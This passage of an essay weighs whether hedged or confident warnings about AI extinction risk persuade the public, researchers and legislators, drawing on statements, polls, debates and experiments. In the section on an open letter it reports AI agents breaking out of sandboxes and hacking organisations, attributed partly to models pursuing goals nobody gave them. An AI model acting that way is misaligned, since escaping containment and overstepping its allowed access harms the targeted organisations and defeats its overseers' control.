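Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thought these omissions made the statement counterproductive. He argued that any real version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Unless countries coordinated, he said, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, but coordinating might require a global body with almost unchecked power. The demand for safety first troubled him most, because he didn't see how existing research could continue under it. He said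 he would have kept quiet about a text that simply read "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he assumed the organisers had added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restricting child labour is far easier. Both have a point. People can say that something is wrong without a draft law, and a campaign that waited for one might never begin. But an inspector can see a child in a factory, whereas researchers can't yet say which training run will produce a superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence therefore depends more on the details that the statement leaves out.

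One of Mowshowitz's readers objected that no technology since fire had met both conditions, so the prohibition would last more or less forever. The history is roughly right, but it proves less than he thought. Societies could let cars onto the roads without a consensus that they were safe because they could count the accidents and then change the cars. Still, the statement does set a higher standard than people have used before, and its supporters ought to admit this. Mowshowitz, who signed it, partly does. He doesn't think anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and takes the text to mean that the risk has to be acceptably low.

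### A letter about broken sandboxes

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), published on 13 October, is about events that had already happened. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and other companies later disclosed incidents of their own. The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and Google's models had each hacked three organisations during tests, and one of Meta's had hacked a company.

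David Lie, a University of Toronto professor, said in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026) that he and his colleagues drafted the letter after talking to people in both AI and computer security. Safety researchers attribute the incidents to models that pursue goals nobody gave them, while security researchers attribute them to companies that failed to secure their systems. The drafters included both explanations in the letter's first paragraph and concluded that AI needs better alignment and stronger sandboxes. A signatory could favor one explanation and still accept that conclusion.

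The scientists make three recommendations. Developers of models that can carry out cyberattacks should immediately adopt strong containment and at first keep them disconnected from the internet. An international body should set standards for connecting them more safely and keep a record of containment failures. Companies must report these failures to the body, which should eventually make them public. The scientists want the reports so that researchers can learn from mistakes, so in terms of the evidence dilemma, reporting is a measure that produces evidence.

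The letter has 420 signatories from 34 countries, including Hinton, Bengio and security specialists such as the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh. Another signatory is Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to fill in the survey of AI researchers because he thought its questions were slanted toward the doomers' view. The signatories are overwhelmingly academics, and the press coverage mentions nobody from MIRI. LeCun didn't sign, although according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) he regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures, which is one of the two explanations in the letter.

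The words "extinction" and "superintelligence" don't appear in the document. Its only forecast is that without immediate changes, future incidents will be "far more damaging" to critical infrastructure. This helps explain how Dietterich and Hinton could both sign it. It also means nobody can cite the 420 names as support for Hinton's view of the risk of extinction.

The letter Hinton signed leaves out a warning he gave in a Guardian interview published the same day. Constantin quotes him as saying that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance". The letter proposes learning from future mistakes, which is consistent with his warning because the letter is about failures that people survive, but the two lead to different priorities. An incident registry is an excellent way to improve containment for systems about as capable as today's, but MIRI would say that it wouldn't help with the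 first system capable of taking over.

Journalists made the proposal sound stronger than it is. The headlines mention a regulator and a body to "enforce" standards, but the signatories ask only for a body that sets standards and records failures. They say companies *must* report incidents but don't say who would compel them. Reuters also reports the argument that voluntary commitments are not enough, a month after six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The letter doesn't mention such commitments, though a compulsory reporting duty would go beyond them.

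### What a signature is worth

None of these documents binds anyone. The companies whose leaders signed the 2023 sentence went on to build much more capable systems, and no signatory had promised not to. Tegmark, in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (2025), argues that the sentence covered up a split between two groups that could both call preventing extinction a priority: people who want their own company or country to build superintelligence first, as safely as possible, and people who want nobody to race.

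Tegmark says he invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign the 2025 statement, and none did. But people may decline to sign for reasons other than disagreement. Tegmark also mentions an employee of one top company who said he would have signed if he hadn't feared for his career. A missing signature is therefore weaker evidence of a person's views than a signature is.

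Vagueness also hurts the people who do sign, because opponents can misrepresent what they want. Mowshowitz thinks the 2023 pause letter damaged the better one-sentence statement that followed, because opponents have used the letter ever since to mock anyone who worries about future AI, including people who never wanted a pause. Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, similarly called the 2025 statement a "Stop AI" letter, although it doesn't call for stopping ordinary AI.

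The defence of such texts is that they made the subject respectable. Before 2023, a computer scientist who talked about extinction risked looking foolish. Afterwards she could point to a list of signatories that began with two Turing Award winners and included a member of Congress. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the 2025 statement on similar grounds, arguing that people can first establish that they care about something and then work out specific plans.

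The timing gives this defence some support. The Bletchley summit, which led to the Safety Report, took place less than six months after the one-sentence statement. But ChatGPT had come out the year before, and governments might have called a summit without any signed statement. There are polls and experiments on the separate question of whether the statements changed public opinion.

Respectability for the subject also doesn't imply support for any one view of it. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign the 2023 sentence, and so could someone who puts it at 99%. A politician who cites it therefore knows that many experts reject a negligible estimate. That is the lower bound Hinton's and Bengio's arguments need, though it rests on the experts' judgement rather than on a measurement. She still doesn't know whether those experts would support the measure in front of her. Mowshowitz suggests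 asking the 2023 signatories who have since changed their tone whether they would still sign. Anyone could send them the same sentence again, and those who declined would have to explain what had made the risk smaller.

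## What polls, debates and experiments show about persuasion

A researcher could test whether hedging persuades people by having one speaker give the same warning to randomly chosen groups, changing only the stated probability. No published study of AI warnings appears to have done this. Researchers have instead polled people, counted votes before and after talks, and compared warnings about extinction with warnings about other things. They have studied the public a good deal, AI researchers somewhat less, and legislators and their staff hardly at all.

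### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark debated LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, before an audience in Toronto. The motion was that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained votes won. Support for the motion started at 67%, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of 3 points against it. LeCun and Mitchell therefore won, although nearly two thirds of the voters still supported the motion.

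This looks like evidence against hedged framing as a way to persuade. Bengio stressed his own uncertainty, and Tegmark asked for humility about what nobody could rule out. Mitchell called their concerns ungrounded speculation, and her side gained support.

But the vote is poor evidence, because the voting system broke down at the end and the organisers had to collect the second vote by email. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied. Global Nerdy, a technology blog, reports a swing of 4 points, and another account reports 6. If 300 people replied, the margin of error on the second vote alone would be about 5 points.

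The scoring also favoured the side that started with fewer votes. If 10% of the people on each side had changed their minds at random, the motion would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, and its support would have fallen from 67% to 63.6%. That is about the swing the organisers recorded, so it could have happened even if neither side argued well. Munk Debates (2023) later announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net swing of 3 points could also mean that 20% moved one way and 23% the other.

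The two sides of the debate were roughly equal in fame, since Bengio and LeCun had shared a Turing Award. However, one side expressed hedged concern and the other dismissed the risk. Nobody argued that disaster was nearly certain, so the result has no bearing on whether MIRI's message would have done better.

### Polls from 2023 to 2026

The clearest sign that public opinion has moved comes from a question about AI ending humanity that YouGov asked Americans in both 2023 and 2026. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

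Conservatives had the same three years to hear Hinton and Bengio, so the warnings can't have persuaded everyone. Liberals may trust scientists more or distrust a Republican government's closeness to AI companies. The AI incidents of 2026 may also have affected liberals more. The poll can't show which of these explanations are right.

Other polls did not all ask the same question, so the apparent steady rise in fear across them may not be real. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found 59% agreement with the same sentence. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most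 Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In September 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

Anna, the imaginary voter who puts the risk at 15%, would agree that preventing extinction should be a priority and say she was concerned about human survival, but she would not call the destruction of humanity likely. If pollsters asked her these questions at different times, she would seem less worried in 2025 and more worried again in 2026, even though her estimate had stayed the same.

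Headlines add to the confusion. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used the word "fear", and Landymore's article on a Politico poll, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), used the stronger word "terrified".

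Naming AI in a poll question also prompts people to call it a risk. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, asked people to list extinction risks in their own words, only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI, according to Rethink Priorities. The figures would probably be higher today, but many people who tell a pollster that AI could end humanity may rarely think about it otherwise.

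People who rejected the one-sentence statement most often said that other problems mattered more. The next most common reason, given by 23.4% of them, was that AI would not cause extinction. A more confident warning might persuade this second group if they believed the speaker. It would do less for people who accept the danger but think it is distant, and Hinton's shorter time span may matter more to them than his percentage.

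The timing of polls is weak evidence of who persuaded whom. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings, but several people had given them, and worry may have been growing before that week. Where pollsters asked about policy, the answers fit the laureates' milder proposals better than MIRI's. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. That doesn't mean people got these ideas from the laureates. Slowing down is also the compromise that someone might choose after hearing only enthusiasts and pessimists argue.

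### Experiments with warnings

Unlike a poll, an experiment can show whether a message changes people's views, because it assigns messages at random. The largest so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms, such as bias, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

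Reading a few headlines about extinction slightly raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rise was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale it was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. Critics had feared that talk of extinction would distract people from present harms, but the researchers found no consistent sign of this. People worried more about present harms than about extinction throughout.

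The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines in the style of the New York Times, which kept differences in writing from affecting the results. They did not vary who gave the warning or how probable it made disaster sound. The result therefore suggests that a warning of extinction can work without coming from a Nobel laureate, though it doesn't show how much a laureate would add.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. People repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues think that reminders of death make people defensive, and that a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention but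 then puts them off.

The ranking can help someone choose a single message, but it measures which messages people prefer, and even the one ranked last of six can change minds. The experiment also didn't compare a cautious warning of extinction with a confident one, so the idea that reminders of death explain the response to MIRI's slogan remains a theory. If it is right, it would also apply to Hinton's warning, since "a 10 to 20% chance" of extinction reminds people of death too.

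Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closer to testing the messenger's effect. The research firm held focus groups with conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026, using dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In the second round, the firm replaced the three names with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and says this had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in.

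This suggests that an event can persuade people who aren't moved by famous names. But the firm didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other things between rounds, such as adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. The three people named also all run AI companies. A conservative who suspects Altman of advertising his product might listen to Hinton, who left Google to speak freely.

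Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. For measures like these, it may hardly matter whether a warning is hedged or confident.

### What a stated number does

A small poll by AI Impacts, the think tank that also surveys AI researchers, hints at how a specific figure affects listeners. The poll asked roughly 570 Americans for their p(doom), showed each one of eleven arguments, and asked again. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

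The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners use it constantly, probably because many participants learned from its wording that experts were less worried than they were themselves. According to a comment on AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. Before reading anything, they had given 24% on average, with a median of 11%.

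Hinton's public figure of 10 to 20% could work the same way. Someone who starts at 2% should raise their estimate on hearing it, but someone who starts at 40% may become less worried. If Hinton gave his private estimate of above 50% instead, both would raise their estimates.

A very high risk estimate can move even people who mostly distrust it. A listener who starts at 10% and moves a fifth of the way towards Hinton's 15%, the middle of his range, ends at 11%. If she instead moves a twentieth of the way towards MIRI's 95%, she ends at about 14%. MIRI could therefore have a quarter of Hinton's credibility and still shift her estimate further. This assumes that she gives MIRI some weight. A listener who decides that its researchers are cranks might not move, or might start to suspect everyone else who warns about AI. The example also doesn't show which figure is right.

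The poll was casual, and some of its results are hard to believe. As a control, AI Impacts included the argument that we should fear for humanity because AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. They also gave lower probabilities when they had to choose from buttons than when they typed a number or moved a slider. If the layout of a form can change someone's p(doom), a shift of one or two points after reading an argument is weak evidence that the argument persuaded them.

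### Testing MIRI's message

Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Soares, MIRI's president, tested an argument much closer to high-confidence pessimism. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the same survey before and after the event.

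The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people had to choose from seven ranges, so the median rises by 20 points if the middle person moves up just one range. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

After an hour of the case for near-certainty, with MIRI's president there to defend it, a sympathetic audience's average estimate was only slightly above 50%. It would have been above 90% if the talk had convinced them of MIRI's conclusion. The shift was still larger than most people would expect from one evening. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, though two people are too few to establish a trend.

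Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of the weaknesses. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and after listening to Soares for an hour they may have felt some pressure to agree with him. The question Kestin and Soares asked also told people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. There was no control group, so nobody knows how the same audience would have responded to an hour with Bengio. He might have raised the average answer by as much, and perhaps the experts wouldn't have lowered theirs.

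Before Soares spoke, 93% of respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterward. Many of those who agreed had put the risk at 40% or lower. They didn't need near-certainty to take the danger seriously, so the confident message could add little for them except a reason to support more drastic measures, which the survey didn't ask about.

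### AI researchers

Hinton and Bengio might be expected to have the most influence on their own field, and the AI Impacts surveys allow a rough check. The first survey ran in 2016, long before either man's public warnings. The 2023 survey ran that autumn, after Hinton had left Google and hundreds of experts had signed the statement on extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was the same in both surveys.

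The warnings may still have had an effect. AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues in 2023, up from two the year before, so it surveyed a somewhat different group. A median can also stay the same when answers away from the middle change. If every researcher at 20% moved to 50%, the median would still be 5%. But the results show no sign that the laureates won over the typical researcher in the first few months.

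The 2023 survey that Bengio cites asked about extinction in several ways, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. For the most general question, which 1,321 people answered, the median was 5% but the average was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Hinton's "10 to 20%" therefore fairly describes the field's average, though the typical researcher gives a lower figure.

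AI Impacts rejects the charge that worried people were more likely to take part. Its invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer to that charge but a less complete one to Dietterich, who objected to the questions themselves. The matching median also makes the 5% look less informed, since people who have barely considered the subject seem to give the same number as everyone else.

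In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle 90% of estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered zero. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 AI models, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Someone who asks a chatbot will probably get a figure near 10% and little indication of how much experts disagree.

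In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he contacted, to learn why experts disagree about the risk. He asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5, but didn't ask for a p(doom).

Of his respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because a researcher can think that MIRI exaggerates and still want colleagues to work on the problem. Hedged framing suits people who hold both views.

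Opinion split on most of the other statements. For example, 42% thought human-level AI was too far away to worry about, and 35% thought people could always turn off an AI that misbehaved. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average, was between 1.0 and 1.3 points for every statement, which is a lot on a five-point scale.

Field found that the least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. Only 21% of all respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence", the argument about subgoals that Bengio and MIRI share. He concludes that unfamiliarity may cause some of the scepticism. That is possible, but the link was fairly weak, and people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read safety research.

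He also ran the closest thing to an experiment on tone. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages to read. One was a sober account of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and another was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI. The others were an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy and, for comparison, a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Readers liked Russell's passage best, but none of the passages changed opinions by a statistically significant amount.

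This is weak evidence that tone doesn't matter. Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, comparing their answers afterwards would be likely to detect only a difference of about a full point or more on the five-point scale, several times what Hoes and Gilardi found for headlines. The passages also differed in author, subject and style, so even a clear difference in answers would not have shown whether tone was the cause.

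Newer surveys include more questions about policy. In one from autumn 2026, more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable models (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). If they are typical of the field, most AI researchers now support the laureates' call for caution. But researchers might want to slow down because they now think extinction is more likely, because they have seen agents break out of sandboxes, or because they fear for their own jobs.

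### Legislators and their staff

The evidence on legislators comes mostly from campaigners' accounts of their own meetings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, reported that most of the British parliamentarians she met knew little about the subject but were willing to listen. Soares argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that officials take the danger more seriously when people state it plainly than when they sound embarrassed by it.

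Both writers have seen more of these meetings than their critics have, and their advice may well be good. But they are judging the success of their own method. Politicians who find the subject ridiculous are less likely to accept a meeting, and those who do accept are often too polite to say what they think. Speaking plainly also doesn't require high confidence, since someone can say without embarrassment that the chance of extinction is one in ten.

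The effect of Hinton's fame is especially hard to separate from that of his message when he briefs legislators. Senators made time for his briefing in September 2026, but they might not have done so for a less famous person with an identical message. The prize may therefore have helped him get their attention before he spoke.

A group could test its briefings by randomly assigning legislators' offices to hear a hedged or a confident version, then checking who supports a bill. If the hedged briefing persuaded 30% of offices and the confident one 40%, a reliable test would need roughly 700 offices, but the United States Congress has only 535 voting members. A test in a single legislature could detect a very large effect but would probably miss a moderate one.

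### "10 to 20%" and "nobody knows"

Outside AI, researchers have tested how people respond to an admission of uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a topic such as unemployment or migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The range reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly, while the verbal statement reduced it more.

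Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, gave a national sample of Americans a forecast of sea-level rise. People trusted the scientists more and were more likely to accept the message when the forecast included both a best and a worst case than when it gave only the most likely figure. Adding only a worst case did not have this effect, and neither did giving both cases and then admitting that unpredictable storm surges made it impossible to know the full effects.

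On this evidence, "10 to 20%" is a sensible way to state the risk, because it is numerical and has both a lower and an upper bound. Hinton tends to weaken it by calling it a wild guess, which resembles the admission about storm surges. He would mislead people if he left this out, but the research suggests that saying it makes people trust him less.

Saying "nobody knows" sets no limits on the probability, so it loses the advantage of stating limits that Howe and colleagues found. Bengio's remark that the probability could be 0.1%, 1% or 90% does set limits, but they are so far apart that listeners may still take it to mean "nobody knows". Saying only that AI *could* cause extinction is like giving a worst case alone. Hinton's firm rejection of anything below 1% may therefore add more to his credibility than his range does, provided listeners believe he has grounds for it.

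The comparison with climate is limited because Hinton's range gives the probability of a single event, which nobody can check in the way that people can eventually measure sea level. Scientists also derive sea-level ranges from physics and records. A listener who knows this has less reason to treat Hinton's range as a sign of careful work, and may think "wild guess" describes it better.

Climate scientists mostly agree that the sea will rise and argue about how much, whereas someone who hears "10 to 20%" from Hinton may then hear "zero concerns" from LeCun. An experiment with one source and no opponent can't show whether a range still persuades people when another expert contradicts it, and the Munk Debate suggests that the opponent may do well.

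A larger problem is that trust and urgency don't always go together. A reader can trust a forecast completely and conclude from it that there is no hurry, while another might distrust MIRI's 95%, settle on 30%, and still find the risk urgent enough to write to her senator. Neither study compared a cautious expert with one who claims near-certainty of disaster, so they support the laureates' choice to give a range but don't show that it works better than MIRI's approach.

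Researchers could easily test this by giving one group a warning with "10 to 20%" and another the same warning with "almost certainly", both under Hinton's name, and then asking how urgently governments should act. If answers on a five-point scale varied as much as those in Field's survey, and the true difference between the groups were a tenth of a point, a reliable test would need about 4,500 people, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third experiment. Repeating the test with an unknown speaker would show how much of the effect depends on Hinton's name. Researchers would have to tell participants afterwards that Hinton never said "almost certainly".

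## Whether hedging weakened the call for urgent action

No experiment has tested whether hedging delayed action on AI, so anyone who thinks it did has to argue from what happened when people warned officials. Soares does so in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks many people who understand the danger describe it too timidly, especially in Washington, and that listeners notice. A campaigner who believes everyone may die but asks only for an annual safety report seems to be hiding something.

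Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. They still toned down their warnings, and the boldest remark was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official, who was already more worried than any of them had sounded, answered that superintelligence might wipe people off the map, and that this could start in as little as three years.

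He also reports that he and Yudkowsky approached roughly seven national security professionals about their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not endorse it publicly. Five out of seven is a high rate, but people can praise a book without accepting its conclusion, as Shlegeris did.

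In September 2026 Jacob Coxon made a similar charge from inside the industry. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Huamani (2026), and was resigning from Anthropic. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his post on X, where he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

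Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Critics suspect AI companies of calling their products dangerous to advertise them, but that explains his behaviour poorly. His sacrifice is good evidence that he means what he says, though it doesn't show that he is right about the danger.

If Coxon is right about his colleagues, the people who see unreleased models are the most worried, but the public hears a calmer account. Hedging would then withhold information that governments need, and a minister who relied on that account would set her priorities by it.

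### Saying less than one believes

In a footnote, Soares explains that his charge of cowardice concerns the content of a warning, not its tone, and he accepts that apparent overconfidence can annoy people and cause a backlash. The charge therefore applies to anyone whose public statements are weaker than their beliefs. It fits Hinton better than Bengio. Hinton has said he thinks the risk is above 50%, yet he usually gives 10 to 20%, and a senator who hears only the lower figure misses important information. Bengio believes what he says in public, that nobody knows the probability, so he would have to overstate his case to sound more certain.

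Overstating a risk can make later warnings less credible. Suppose an adviser thinks each of ten unrelated dangers has a 10% chance of happening, but says 50% every time to get a minister's attention. Only one of the ten then happens. That result is about 40 times more likely if the true chances were 10% than if they were 50%. The minister will learn to discount his figures, and she will still discount them when he really means 50%. Nobody can check forecasts of extinction this way, but the people who make them also forecast dates, capabilities and accidents, which anyone can check.

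MIRI's leaders aren't overstating their confidence, because they believe disaster is nearly certain. But they may still lose credibility if they treat their conclusion as obvious when speaking to people who don't find it obvious. A listener who thinks of objections and hears none answered may decide that the speaker hasn't considered them.

The other reply to Soares is that a modest probability already justifies strong measures. By the threshold formula, a precaution is worth taking at a 1% risk if it is effective enough and its burden is small enough, so someone who puts the risk at 10% doesn't need to say 90%. Coxon's own post is evidence that a warning can spread very widely without claiming that disaster is likely. He wrote that the people building AI believe it *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the post had over 150 million views by September 10, according to Forlini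 (2026). Evan Hubinger supported him with a figure of more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Forlini complained that Coxon didn't tell people what to do about the risk. That weakness is separate from hedging, and a more confident warning could have it too. Still, the reply to Soares works only if listeners multiply the probability by the size of the loss. A busy official may hear "10%", correctly conclude that catastrophe probably won't happen, and make the mistake of deciding on that basis alone.

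### Uncertainty in the laboratory

Economists have tested how uncertainty about a catastrophe affects people's willingness to prevent it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game for real money in groups of ten. The researchers designed the game with climate change in mind but didn't tell the players, so the results may apply to other dangers too.

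Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips to the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Each of the ten players received €0.05 for every chip the group contributed. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but nobody had to keep a pledge.

In one version, the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. In another, they knew the threshold, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups avoided it. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not make groups less successful at avoiding it.

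Barrett and Dannenberg then made the threshold uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. The average contribution fell from about 151 chips to 77, and nine of the ten groups contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding disaster. The tenth had a 7% chance but did not avoid it. When both the loss and the threshold were uncertain, three groups had a chance of between 9 and 20%, and none of them avoided disaster either.

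Self-interest explains the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have contributed 135 chips. The last player's 15 chips cost her €6, return €0.75 and save her €15, so she contributes. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to her. With the €0.05 return, she gets €0.20 for a chip that costs her €1, although the chip is worth €2 to the whole group.

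The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty a group can stand. If the possible thresholds cover a range of $R$ chips, one more expensive chip is worth $15/R + 0.05$ euros to the player who buys it. That is at least its price of €1 when

$$R \le \frac{15}{1-0.05} \approx 15.8.$$

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested the prediction with five ranges and 500 students.

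| Threshold in chips | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. With a range of 10, even the six groups that weren't certain to avoid disaster had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results, so the second paper probably reuses the 2012 groups rather than replicating the finding.

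People in these games knew the odds of each possible threshold, which people don't know for AI. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that groups do worse still when they don't know the odds, while others find no significant difference. It is therefore unclear whether a speaker would help a group cooperate by replacing "nobody knows" with a range.

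### Which uncertainty the AI warnings convey

Hinton's percentages are mainly about whether disaster will happen, which is closer to uncertainty about the loss. Suppose the players know that the threshold is 150 chips, but falling short brings disaster only some of the time. If the others contribute their share, a player's own share costs her €5.25 after the return, so she should contribute when her expected loss from falling short is more than €5.25. If the loss is €15, the chance of disaster must be above 35%. If it is €150, a 3.5% chance is enough. Hinton's "10 to 20%" therefore need not discourage cooperation when the loss is very large.

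Bengio more often describes uncertainty about the threshold. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he returns to his image of a car in fog, this time with his children and grandson beside him. The driver may be right that there is a precipice without knowing how far away it is. Each AI company can then tell itself that its next model won't go over the edge, and that stopping alone would only give a rival the lead.

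Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) similarly reports that executives and researchers at AI companies increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own, and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint. They seem to accept the danger already, so a more frightening warning would not by itself give any company a reason to stop first.

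MIRI doesn't know where the threshold is either. It is confident about what happens after somebody builds a superintelligence, but not about when somebody will. Its confidence might still help, even though uncertainty about the loss did no damage in the game. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the loss around the same average of €15, whereas MIRI wants people to believe that the average is much higher.

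Suppose disaster would cost each player €100. At a 15% chance of disaster, the expected loss is €15, and players should still cooperate when the threshold is uncertain over a range of about 16 chips, as in the experiment. At a 95% chance, the expected loss is €95, and the formula gives a range of 100 chips, just enough for the 100–200 game, in which nearly every real group failed completely. So if MIRI could convince everyone that its estimate is right, people might be able to cooperate without knowing where the threshold is. This is a better argument for high-confidence pessimism than the claim that blunt speakers seem more sincere, but nobody has tested it in the laboratory, and it requires nearly all the players to be convinced.

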